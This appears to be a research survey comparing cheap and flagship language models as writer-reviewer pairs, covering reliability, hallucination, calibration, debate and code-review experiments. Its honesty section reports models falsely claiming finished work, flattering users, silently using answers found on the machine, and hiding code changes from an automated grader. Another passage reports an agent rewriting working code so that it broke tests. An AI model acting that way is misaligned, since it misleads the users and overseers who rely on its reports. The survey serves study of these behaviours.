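A review loop involves more than short questions. The models read files, call tools and take many steps, any of which can go differently the next time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times each on two sets of such tasks, one of general research and one of airline customer service. They wanted to measure reliability separately from accuracy, so their consistency score rewards a model for getting the same result every time, whether or not the result is right:

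```
consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²
```

Here p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed.

On this measure, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model knows more ways to solve a problem and so varies more from run to run. Their result seems to contradict Kelly and colleagues' because the two studies score consistency differently. If a small model fails a hard task all five times, Rabanser and colleagues give it a perfect score, while Kelly and colleagues give it zero. A larger model that solves the same task three times out of five is more useful, but its consistency score on Rabanser and colleagues' measure is close to zero.

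Both kinds of consistency matter in a pair. If a writer always fails in the same way, its developer can identify the tasks it gets wrong and send them to a flagship, but if it fails at random, somebody has to check all of its work.

Larger models did better on most of the other measures. They generally coped better with changed conditions, broke fewer rules in the customer service tasks, and estimated their own success more accurately. Most models handled simulated tool failures well, but many were sensitive to simple rewording of their instructions. This could cause problems in a planner-executor workflow, where another model writes the executor's instructions and may word them differently on each run.

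In the comparison of small and large models, size is hard to separate from age because several of the small models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were old, and the newest models in the study were mostly large. The customer service set also had only 26 usable tasks. Rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the choice of judge, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field.

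Reliability, averaged over consistency, robustness and self-assessment, improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose considerably. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with 90% accuracy and unpredictable failures can be a useful assistant because a person checks its work, but may be unacceptable without that person. A workflow that replaces the person with a second model relies on that model to check the work.

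### Generation and price tier

A newer model can differ more from its predecessor than a cheap model does from an expensive one. Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, which costs a third less per token. Each model attempted 15 tasks five times each in the same coding tool. Twelve tasks involved designing software systems, and three involved upgrading existing projects.

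On the design tasks, both models attempted the right job in 75% of runs, but Sonnet 4.6's designs followed established practice more often (90%, compared with 78%). For one design, Sonnet 4.6 met that standard in four runs out of five and Sonnet 5 in one. On the upgrades, Sonnet 5 attempted the right job in all 15 runs and Sonnet 4.6 in nine. Five of Sonnet 4.6's six failures came from a single task, in which it installed version 1.22.1 every time because the documentation mentioned it, although the user had asked for 1.22.0. Retrying can't fix a failure this consistent, and that one task accounts for almost all of the 40-point difference between the models.

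Sonnet 5's token use was far less predictable than Sonnet 4.6's. On one design task, Sonnet 5 used 16,000 tokens in one run and 6.6 million in another. Its typical run on the design tasks used 12 times as many tokens as Sonnet 4.6's, but its average cost was slightly lower. This is hard to explain unless most of the extra tokens were cached text billed at a steep discount. An upgrade cost $2.01 on average with Sonnet 5 and $0.55 with Sonnet 4.6. Both models ran at their default effort settings, so some of these differences may come from effort.

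Microsoft's test shows that two models in the same price tier can behave very differently. It doesn't show that generation matters more than tier, because it includes only one tier. The scores from Kelly and colleagues allow a rough comparison:

| Tier | Older model | Newer model | Gain in consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 5.1: 49.7% | 5.2: 73.7% | 24.0 points |
| Claude Opus | 5: 47.3% | 5.5: 63.0% | 15.7 points |
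| Claude Sonnet | 5: 32.9% | 5.5: 67.6% | 34.7 points |
| GPT Luna | 5.6: 28.6% | 6: 25.6% | −3.0 points |

Sonnet 5.5 scored 18 points higher than Fable 5.1, a flagship that Anthropic released in the same month, and only six points lower than the newer flagship, Fable 5.2. For these models, one generation made more difference than one or two price tiers. This wasn't true at the bottom of OpenAI's range, where GPT-6 Luna was no more consistent than the previous Luna and far less consistent than GPT-5.6 Sol (54.2%), a higher-tier model from the older generation. The price tier therefore seems to matter most for the very cheapest models. These results come from one benchmark of deliberately awkward questions, though, and the developers changed much more than size between generations.

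### Guessing instead of declining

A model that doesn't know something can decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering, measures how often models guess instead:

```
hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)
```

The formula excludes questions the model gets right, so the rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model guessed. It is easy to misread as the share of all the model's answers that are false.

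This can reverse a comparison between a cheap model and a flagship. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, the net score being the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Fable therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which gives it a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. (The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be about six points higher or lower.) The same arithmetic for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Ember, using the figures given earlier for those models, produces these approximate results:

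| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35% | 23% | 42% | 35% |
| Muse Ember | 21.1% | 13.7% | 65.2% | 17.4% |

Haiku has a lower hallucination rate than the flagship model in its family but gives about twice as many wrong answers, because it has much less knowledge. Ember gives about as many wrong answers as Fable and far fewer right ones. The columns for right and wrong answers would matter most to someone choosing a model to work alone.

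The hallucination rate matters in a pair because it affects whether a program can tell when to pass a question on. When Ember lacks an answer, it usually declines to give one, which a program can detect. Fable seldom lacks the answer, but when it does, it guesses more than half the time, and a guess looks much like any other answer. A cheap writer that always defers to Fable would repeat those guesses too.

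Price and size are poor guides to the hallucination rate. Two large Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rates on the current list, at about 4%. The next lowest is 8%, for the tiny LFM3-1.7B. Cheap models can also come close to expensive ones on knowledge. In an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis put Gemini 3 Flash at 54% accuracy and the more expensive Gemini 3 Pro at 56%. Models in general have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a right one.

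### Honesty about finished work

A reviewer has to rely partly on what the writer reports, such as whether it ran the tests. Developers publish some results on the accuracy of such reports in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic (2026), in its summaries of these cards, compares Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the more expensive Claude Opus 5.5. The comparison is useful because the two models are close in ability, scoring 167.9 and 169.1 respectively on Anthropic's own capability index.

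The results are mixed:

- In about 4,100 simulated sessions, an AI judge looked for eight kinds of misleading behavior, including flattery and claims to have finished work that wasn't done. Opus did better on most of them.
- On factual questions, Sonnet's balance of right and wrong answers was worse than that of the other Claude models in the comparison, apart from the older Sonnet 5.
- On MASK, a public test of whether a model will say something it believes is false when a user or its instructions push it to, Sonnet held to its beliefs more often than Opus. Sonnet 5 did better than either.
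- When the answer to a programming task was lying within reach on the computer, Sonnet used it without telling the user slightly less often than Opus did.
- Anthropic gave Sonnet records of training sessions in which Claude had hidden changes to code from an automated grader, and asked it to summarize the work. Sonnet mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time, about as often as Opus.

The cheaper model was ahead on two tests, level on one and behind on two. Anthropic's summary gives few exact figures, so it's hard to tell how much these differences matter. Anthropic also tested its own models, and in the first test it used another AI model as the judge. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest of the current Claude models, the summary covers election questions and resistance to misuse but not honesty, so the published comparison leaves out the model furthest in ability from the expensive one.

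Results again differed between generations. Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of the eight misleading behaviors, but it did worse on MASK and gave slightly more wrong answers to the factual questions.

### Confidence after the work is done

Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. They scored the ratings in three ways, which Models A, B and C from the introduction can illustrate. All three models were right 80% of the time, but A varied its confidence to match its accuracy, while B always stated 95% and C always stated 80%.

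| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Brier error (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Calibration error is the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. Unlike the overconfidence gap, it doesn't let overconfidence on some answers cancel out underconfidence on others. Discrimination is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has higher confidence. The Brier error is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, which is why it separates A from C.

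Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration generally improved with model size and was noticeably better in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination mostly improved on the customer service tasks but not on the general research tasks, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. A newer or larger model may therefore estimate its overall success rate more accurately without being much better at identifying which of its answers are wrong, the ability that an escalation rule depends on.

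Mistakes in the test can make a model look overconfident. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. On a task with a wrong answer key, an agent that was sure of a correct solution would lose marks for accuracy and appear overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues counted only the 26 tasks without known errors, self-assessment scores improved more than any others compared with the full set.

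Long tasks are harder to judge than single answers. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that an agent's stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over the whole task also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

They also point out that good calibration at each step doesn't guarantee good calibration for the whole task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, states 95% confidence in each, and is right 95% of the time at each. If the errors are independent, it gets all ten steps right about 60% of the time. If the errors all fall in the same 5% of runs, it gets all ten right 95% of the time. The agent is equally well calibrated at each step in both cases, so a reviewer that sees only the stated confidences can't tell which case applies.

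Models also express doubt in words. Kelly and colleagues had their AI judge read the failed answers and found that Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second judge put Anthropic's figure at 26% but found the same order. Hedging varied more by developer than by price. The researchers didn't check the correct answers for hedging, so Anthropic's models may hedge more often in general, in which case a reviewer would learn little from their hedging.

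### Errors that two models share

Suppose a writer and a reviewer each get 90% of some class of problems right. Those scores don't show how often both are wrong on the same problem. If their errors are independent, that happens on only 1% of the problems. If they make the same errors, it happens on 10%, and the reviewer will approve every bad draft.

There is some evidence that models share errors. Kelly and colleagues looked at questions that at least three models had failed and found that, on average, 61% of the failed tries fell on one of a question's four versions, compared with 43% expected by chance. In one set of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and models rarely failed the other three. In Microsoft's test, neither Sonnet 4.6 nor Sonnet 5 got the project configuration right in any upgrade, because the documentation left out steps that both models needed.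 A second model with the same documentation would probably have missed them too.

Other errors should be much easier for a second model to catch. When a small model works out the right result but then writes a different final answer, a reviewer only has to compare the two, which takes less ability than solving the problem. A cheap model may therefore be a better partner than its consistent accuracy suggests, if the reviewer sees its working.

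None of these tests gives a model an objection and records how it responds. MASK comes closest, but it tests whether a model will say something it doesn't believe, so a writer that honestly changes its mind because of a bad objection would pass.

Whether a review helps can depend on how the writer responds to objections. Suppose a writer gets 90 of 100 drafts right, and a reviewer spots 8 of the 10 bad drafts but also wrongly objects to 10 of the good ones. If the writer accepts every objection, it repairs 8 drafts and breaks 10, leaving 88 right, fewer than before the review. If it accepts only the sound objections, it ends with 98 right.

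## Experiments on debate between weaker and stronger models

Debate experiments let researchers measure how often a model defers to other models and check whether it was right to. Several put weaker and stronger models in the same debate. Most of the weaker models are considerably less capable than the cheap models of late 2026, and most of the tasks are exam questions or puzzles, whose answers are much shorter than a piece of code.

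### The standard protocol

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write down the protocol that most of these experiments follow. In slightly simplified form:

```
Round 0:         g_i(0) ~ l_i( question )
Rounds 1 to T:   g_i(t) ~ l_i( question, g_i(t−1), all g_j(t−1) with j ≠ i )
Final answer:    majority vote over g_1(T), …, g_N(T)
```

N is the number of models and T is the number of debate rounds. l_i is the i-th model, and g_i(t) is its response in round t, which contains an answer and the reasons for it. The sign ~ means that the model draws its response at random from its own probabilities. Each model first answers alone. In each later round, it reads its own previous response and those of the other models, then answers again. A vote after the last round decides the final answer.

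Suppose three models answer a question with 12, 12 and 15. If the third model reads the others' reasons and switches to 12, all three agree, but the majority answer is still 12. Debate only changes the team's result when it changes which answer has the majority, so a fair test compares the vote after the debate with a vote on the first answers.

### Adding a weaker model

Wynn and colleagues made that comparison with teams of three drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On their own, these models got 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% of a set of exam questions right. The teams debated for two rounds on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, and the researchers repeated everything five times. These are the accuracies of the vote before and after debate for some of the teams:

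| Team | Common sense | Exam questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| 2 GPT-4o mini, 1 Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |
| 2 GPT-4o mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| 1 GPT-4o mini, 2 Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| 3 Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
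| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |

Across all ten teams, the vote got worse in 21 of 30 comparisons. Wynn and colleagues stress that this happened even when stronger models were in the majority. But teams with two copies of GPT-4o mini lost at most 2.2 points, which could easily be chance. The clear case is the team of two Llamas and one Mistral, which lost about seven or eight points on every benchmark. Three Llamas lost about four, so replacing one Llama with the weaker Mistral roughly doubled the loss.

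More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and a model was most likely to drop a right answer when no other model had given it. Telling the models they would earn a payoff for each correct answer didn't reduce the harmful changes. The debate prompt may have contributed, since its instructions are to use the other models' reasoning as advice and give an updated answer.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested teams of ten, made up of either ten copies of one model or five copies each of two. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with awkwardly large numbers, and from difficult science, logic and accounting exams. Every team member answered once and revised twice. In some teams the members debated, and in others they revised without seeing their teammates' answers, which the researchers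 call self-correction.

| Mixed team and task | Debate | Self-correction | Better single-model team (debate / self-correction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama, GSM-Hard | 33.7% | 35.0% | 58.8% / 61.0% |
| Qwen and Llama, exams | 48.3% | 51.7% | 60.7% / 66.7% |
| Llama and Ministral, GSM-Hard | 62.0% | 50.0% | 39.3% / 48.3% |
| Llama and Ministral, exams | 48.0% | 54.5% | 62.0% / 65.3% |

The mixed team did worse than a team of its better model in six of the eight comparisons. Persuasion explains very little of this, because the gap was about as large in the teams that exchanged nothing. Giving half the votes to a weaker model seems to have caused most of the gap. Debate then lowered the mixed team's score by another 1.3 to 6.5 points in three cases and raised it by 12 points in the fourth, where Llama and Ministral together did far better than either did alone.

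The largest gap, a 25-point drop on GSM-Hard, also isn't good evidence about mixing models, because the mixed team probably faced a harder sample of problems. A single Qwen got 25.6% of the problems right on its first try, but in the mixed team of five Qwens and five Llamas, at least one model had the right first answer on only 19.3%.

### Changes that need no debate

A model may change its answer simply because somebody asks again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often this happens, using five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 exam questions. On the 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions:

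| What the copy saw | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing from its peers | 37.0% |
| Its peers' answers | 46.9% |
| Its peers' answers and reasons | 50.6% |

More than half of the answers that changed when a copy was shown its peers' answers also changed when it was shown none. Without this control, all the changes would have looked like effects of debate.

Hao and colleagues then tested for conformity, using only the answers a copy had kept when it reconsidered alone. When the copy saw its peers' answers without their reasons, it switched to a peer's answer 29.3% of the time. These switches did about as much good as harm: 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

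Whether conformity helps depends mainly on whether the peers are right. In a further test, the researchers used the answer key to set how many of a copy's four peers were right. The copy's accuracy was 5.6% when none was right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. In the ordinary runs, about half of the copies that kept a wrong answer had no correct peer.

Despite the gains, the final vote was no more accurate after the copies read one another's answers and reasons than after they reconsidered alone. It was right 77.35% of the time in both cases, compared with 76.2% for a vote on the first answers, although the exchange used 57% more tokens.

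Debate did worse in Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests of single-model teams. Self-correction beat it in all six comparisons, by 1.7 to 27.6 points, and debate used two to three times as many tokens. The two smallest leads, both with Llama, on GSM-Hard and the exams, could be due to chance. The largest was with Ministral on GSM-Hard. On 96% of the problems that Ministral teams solved by self-correction but failed in debate, at least one debater had started with the right answer.

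### Debate as a martingale

Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, cites a proof that could explain why debate so often adds nothing to a vote. It treats the models' belief in the right answer as a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is its present value:

```
E[ p(t+1) | everything up to round t ] = p(t)
```

p(t) is the probability that a model assigns to the right answer in round t. It can rise or fall in any one debate, but on average it does not change.

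As a small example with this property, suppose three copies of a model each give the right answer a probability of 60%. Each copy samples an answer according to its probabilities, then reads the other two copies' answers. Its new probability for the right answer is halfway between its old one and the share of the other two that answered correctly.

| Peers who are right | Chance | New belief in the right answer |
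|---|---|---|
| Both | 36% | 80% |
| One | 48% | 55% |
| Neither | 16% | 30% |

The average new belief is still 60% (0.36 × 80% + 0.48 × 55% + 0.16 × 30%). A majority vote on the first answers is right 64.8% of the time. If the copies answer again from their new beliefs, the vote is right only 63.9% of the time, because their errors are now correlated.

The example relies on strong assumptions. Each copy's answers are right exactly as often as its belief implies. A right answer influences the copies just as much as a wrong one, which means they can't tell a good argument from a bad one. All the copies also start out equally good and have equal influence.

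Models of unequal strength break the last assumption, and debate between them can help or hurt. Suppose a strong model assigns the right answer a probability of 80% and two weak models each assign it 50%, for an average of 60%. If the weak models move halfway toward the strong one and it doesn't change, the average rises to 70%. If only the strong model moves, halfway toward the weak ones, the average falls to 55%. A mixed debate can therefore beat a vote if the weaker models revise their answers more than the stronger one does.

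### When the stronger model persuades

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) studied debate between models using logic puzzles. Each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. Three models each propose a role for every character, then discuss the characters one by one, revising their proposals as they go. A vote decides each role, and a stronger model can break ties.

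Debate appeared to improve results substantially. In one comparison, the share of four-character puzzles that the team solved completely rose from 17.3% to 69.3% with debate, and the share of eight-character puzzles rose from 3.3% to 36.0%. But the experiment had no control in which the models worked through the puzzle again alone, one character at a time, so some of the gain may have come from the extra work rather than the debate.

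Wu and colleagues also tracked models that started in a wrong majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer in 34.4% of these cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%. The researchers see this as a sign that weak models defer to the group. It could also mean that Flash-Lite couldn't solve the puzzles, since a model has to find the right answer before it can defend it against a majority. When models started in a right majority, each model stayed right more than 97% of the time.

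Good reasoning from a strong model didn't always help its teammates. On eight-character puzzles, models that received high-quality arguments from GPT-5 mini ended up right 80% of the time, compared with 93% for those that received them from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. Wu and colleagues suggest that weak models can't judge the quality of the arguments they receive. The makeup of the teams gives this some support, because GPT-4.1 mini's teammates included Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the strongest models in the study, while GPT-5 mini's included Flash-Lite. The difference may therefore be due more to the models receiving the arguments than to the models making them.

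*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) describes the closest experiment to a debate between cheap and expensive models. It tested ten pairings of a weak model with a strong one on 798 multiple-choice questions, using teams of two copies of the weak model and one of the strong model. The models spoke in turn for four rounds, each reading everything said so far. Alone, the weak models averaged 41.3% and the strong ones 62.3%.

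Speaking order had a large effect on which answer the team chose. When the two sides' separate answers differed and the team settled on one of them, it chose the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. The team's accuracy was 68.8% with the strong model first and 66.4% with it last.

The strong model won most of these disagreements even though the weak models outnumbered it two to one. The teams also did better than the strong model alone, which suggests the weak models contributed something, but Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the strong model would have gained as much by reconsidering alone for four rounds.

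They then told some models to be either more or less agreeable, meaning willing to accept others' views. The strong model spoke last in all these debates.

| Instruction | Strong model's answer wins | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Strong model less agreeable | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Strong model more agreeable | 47.8% | 61.3% |
| Weak models less agreeable | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| Weak models more agreeable | 62.6% | 66.4% |
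| Strong model less agreeable, weak models more | 71.4% | 67.2% |

An agreeable strong model did the most harm, lowering the team's score below what the strong model scored alone. But the team didn't score highest when the strong model won most often. In the last row, the weak models gave way too readily and presumably abandoned some right answers. Telling models to be more or less talkative mostly changed the length of their arguments.

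### What models say and what they hold

These experiments measure a model's position only by its answer. A reviewer and a writer also exchange a great deal of agreement and criticism, and *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested whether what the models say changes along with their positions.

Qian used 50 multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Nobody can mark the answers right or wrong, so the study shows whether debate changes positions but not whether it improves them. The debaters came in three combinations:

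- three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra
- three models from one family, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol
- three models from different developers, namely Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling

Each model first chose an answer and wrote a paragraph defending it. The models then debated in pairs for four turns or in groups of three for five turns. On each turn, a model replied to one message, rated how much it agreed with it, and restated its own answer and position. The others saw only the reply. For each turn, the model received an instruction to look for common ground, an instruction to test the other position hard, or one that required neither.

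Depending on the combination, the models strongly agreed with the message in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies when asked to find common ground, but in only 9.5% to 19.3% when asked to be hostile. With no instruction about tone, they mostly agreed. Outright rejection was rare, with 9 cases in 7,797 replies.

Pairing models from different developers produced more disagreement. In hostile turns between two models, copies of Terra leaned toward disagreement in 12.0% of replies, compared with 43.7% for models from different developers. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the replies without seeing the original ratings and matched them in 82% to 92% of cases.

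Yet the models hardly ever changed their answers. In debates between two models, they switched on 4.1% of turns when both were copies of one model, 5.2% when they came from the same family, and 4.8% when they came from different developers. By the end of a debate, a model still held its original answer in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. For example, in one exchange about university education, Inkling and Terra had chosen the same answer, and Terra attacked two of Inkling's reasons. Inkling accepted both corrections and rewrote its explanation, but kept its answer.

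The average is low partly because the models often agreed in the first place. Qian's breakdown gives a rough estimate of how often models switched answers just after the other model objected: between 20% and 25% of the time when GPT-5.6 models were paired with each other, and about 12% when the models came from different developers. The mixed pairs raised more than twice as many objections as the identical pairs, but each objection was about half as likely to change an answer.

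Most switches came when a model said it strongly agreed with an objection to its own position. Models that did so changed their answer every time in the GPT-5.6 pairs and 55% of the time in the mixed pairs, while models that kept disagreeing switched at most 3.1% of the time. The link between strong agreement and switching is nearly true by definition, since a model that fully accepts a case against its answer has little reason to keep it.

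In debates between two GPT-5.6 models of different price tiers, tier made little visible difference to how often a model changed its answer. The cheap Luna had changed its answer by the end in 5.7% of comparisons, and the higher-tier Sol in 5.5%. Terra, which was paired with either Luna or Sol, changed most often, at 12.4%. The debates covered only 50 questions, so even Terra's higher rate may not mean much.

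Qian also read the probabilities behind the answers for Qwen and Inkling, whose developers release the models publicly. After an objection, Qwen's agreement with its own earlier paragraph fell by about one point on a seven-point scale, typically from agreeing completely to mostly agreeing. The probability of its chosen answer stayed above 90%, so an argument could weaken a model's support for its own reasons without changing its conclusion. Inkling's ratings barely moved.

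In a final experiment, Qian secretly instructed one model in a mixed pair to oppose whatever it had just read. The other model leaned toward disagreement in 76.0% of its replies, compared with 25.7% when the same debates ran without that instruction. But it changed its answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction. A reviewer required to find fault might have a similar effect on a writer, with more argument on both sides and very few changes of mind.

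Qian's explanation is that the models all have the same prompt and much the same knowledge, so they seldom give each other new information. In one of the rare switches, a model changed its answer because the other pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the first had not considered. Qian recommends giving debaters different information or tools instead of relying on differences between models, but did not test this.

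Sela also studied questions without right answers and found that a mix of small models gave more varied views. Seven evaluators, each assigned a value such as security or simplicity, read a debate and ranked three policy options. When the evaluators were seven different models instead of copies of one, a measure of how much their first choices clustered fell from 70.9% to 46.1% on child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% on housing. The evaluators never spoke to one another, so this shows that different models start with different views, but not whether they would keep them under pressure.

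### Confidence during a debate

Debate could also make models more confident without making them more accurate. Qian's results suggest that much of the increase in confidence comes before the models have argued. Qwen gave the option it went on to choose a probability of 45.9% when it saw only the question, and 93.0% on its next turn, when its own answer was part of the discussion. For Inkling, the probability rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. After that first jump, the average rise per turn was 3.4 points for Qwen and 0.6 for Inkling. Qian attributes the jump to the mere act of stating an answer. If that is right, most of the increase in a model's confidence happens once it has written down a verdict, even if it hasn't yet read the other side.

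Before any debate, most answers from Bertalanič and Fortuna's models already had a stated confidence of 100 out of 100, which left almost no room for it to rise. On the exam questions, stated confidence was an even weaker sign of whether an answer was right after debate than after self-correction, in which a model reconsiders its answer alone. Qwen's stated confidence was 4.2 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones after self-correction, but only 1.4 points higher after debate. For Ministral, the difference was 2.5 points after self-correction and 0.5 after debate. A rule that escalates the least confident answers would therefore work worse after these debates than after self-correction.

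### Why some models yield and others don't

Qian's models hardly move, while the small models in other experiments abandon right answers in large numbers. The reported rates look impossible to reconcile:

| Study | Models | Questions | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | 7 to 8 billion parameters, a short rationale before the answer | Mathematics and exams | 20% to 70% |
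| Bertalanič and Fortuna | Qwen3-8B, long reasoning before the answer | Mathematics and exams | 2.2% to 6.1% |
| Hao and colleagues | GPT-4o | Exam questions on which copies disagreed | 50.6% |
| Qian | GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling | Opinions | 4.1% to 5.2% |

The findings conflict partly because the two rates count different things. Hao and colleagues' rate covers only the questions on which the copies had disagreed, about a fifth of the total. If the copies would have kept the answers they agreed on, about 11% of all answers would have changed. Qian's rate includes every turn on which the other model had just agreed, and it is several times higher when only the turns after an objection are counted.

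The first two rows of the table suggest another cause. Two models of about the same size did the same tasks under the same protocol, and the one that reasoned at length before answering changed its answers far less often. The trial was small and included only one reasoning model, but it suggests that how a cheap model was trained to reason may matter more here than its size. Qian's models also reasoned before every reply. With debate, the reasoning model in the table scored 90% on the exam questions, compared with 87% with self-correction, but debate did slightly worse on GSM-Hard.

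A larger model without long reasoning was no better at resisting its peers' answers. In a team of ten copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an average of 96.5% gave the same answer after the last round, and no team answer changed between the second and third rounds. But only 58.6% of the answers were correct, compared with 63.0% after self-correction. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this extreme conformity and report a rate of 95.4%, but their measure counts every model that matches its peers' most common answer, even if it gave that answer from the start.

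The type of question probably matters too. A peer can point to a mistake in the working of a mathematics problem, but can only offer another consideration on an opinion question. None of these experiments tested the same models with the same protocol on both kinds of question, so nobody knows how much of the difference this explains.

The wording of the request affects how often a model changes its answer. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o its previous answers to difficult science questions, with no other models involved. It changed 8.8% of its answers when asked simply to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

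Finally, models differ in how easily a bad argument sways them. Hao and colleagues gave three models a wrong answer from a single peer, either alone or with a plausible but false argument for it. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when it came alone and 87.0% when it came with an argument. The rates were 20.0% and 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 23.4% and 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. The researchers had picked questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so its rates are probably inflated. Still, the argument made all three models more likely to adopt the wrong answer, which suggests that a reviewer's detailed explanation can make a mistaken finding more likely to be accepted.

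## Experiments on a single review pass

A code review produces a program rather than the vote that ends a debate over an exam question, so researchers can test the code before and after the review. They can then count separately how many failing drafts the review repaired and how many working drafts it broke.

### Claude and GPT-5.5 as each other's reviewers

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this count for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model wrote Python programs for 116 competitive-programming problems of medium or high difficulty, all published too recently for either model to have seen the solutions in training. Each then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run any code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or an improved version, and the researchers checked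 whether that program passed hidden tests.

| Writer | Reviewer | Passes before → after | Drafts repaired | Drafts broken | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% → 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% → 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% → 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% → 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

Claude's reviews greatly improved GPT-5.5's work, while GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's work worse. When the two models reviewed Claude's drafts, each repaired three of the ten that had failed, but Claude broke three working drafts and GPT-5.5 broke 13.

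One of those 13 drafts solved a problem about finding medians in a moving window of numbers. Claude's program kept the numbers in a sorted list, and it passed. GPT-5.5 rewrote the program to use heaps instead, a data structure that gives quick access to the largest or smallest item, and the new version failed.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 tends to start over when it is unsure, whereas Claude tends to make one small repair. Their evidence is thin. They didn't count rewrites, and their list of cases attributes the small repair they cite as typical of Claude to GPT-5.5 reviewing its own work. In one of their examples of GPT-5.5 starting over, it only deleted one safeguard.

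A different experiment did find a similar contrast. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents projects whose written instructions no longer matched the code. OpenAI's agent rewrote working code to fit the instructions in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those. Anthropic's agent never did this. Adding one sentence to the instructions stopped the rewriting, so the behavior may be fairly easy to change.

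In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, the cheapest way to get the best result was to use Claude without a reviewer, which cost $0.23 and took 86 seconds per task. Having Claude review GPT-5.5's drafts cost nearly twice as much, took 112 seconds, and did slightly worse. Review made sense only when the drafts had to come from GPT-5.5. In that case, each additional passing program cost about $1.40 with Claude as the reviewer and $0.95 with GPT-5.5 reviewing itself.

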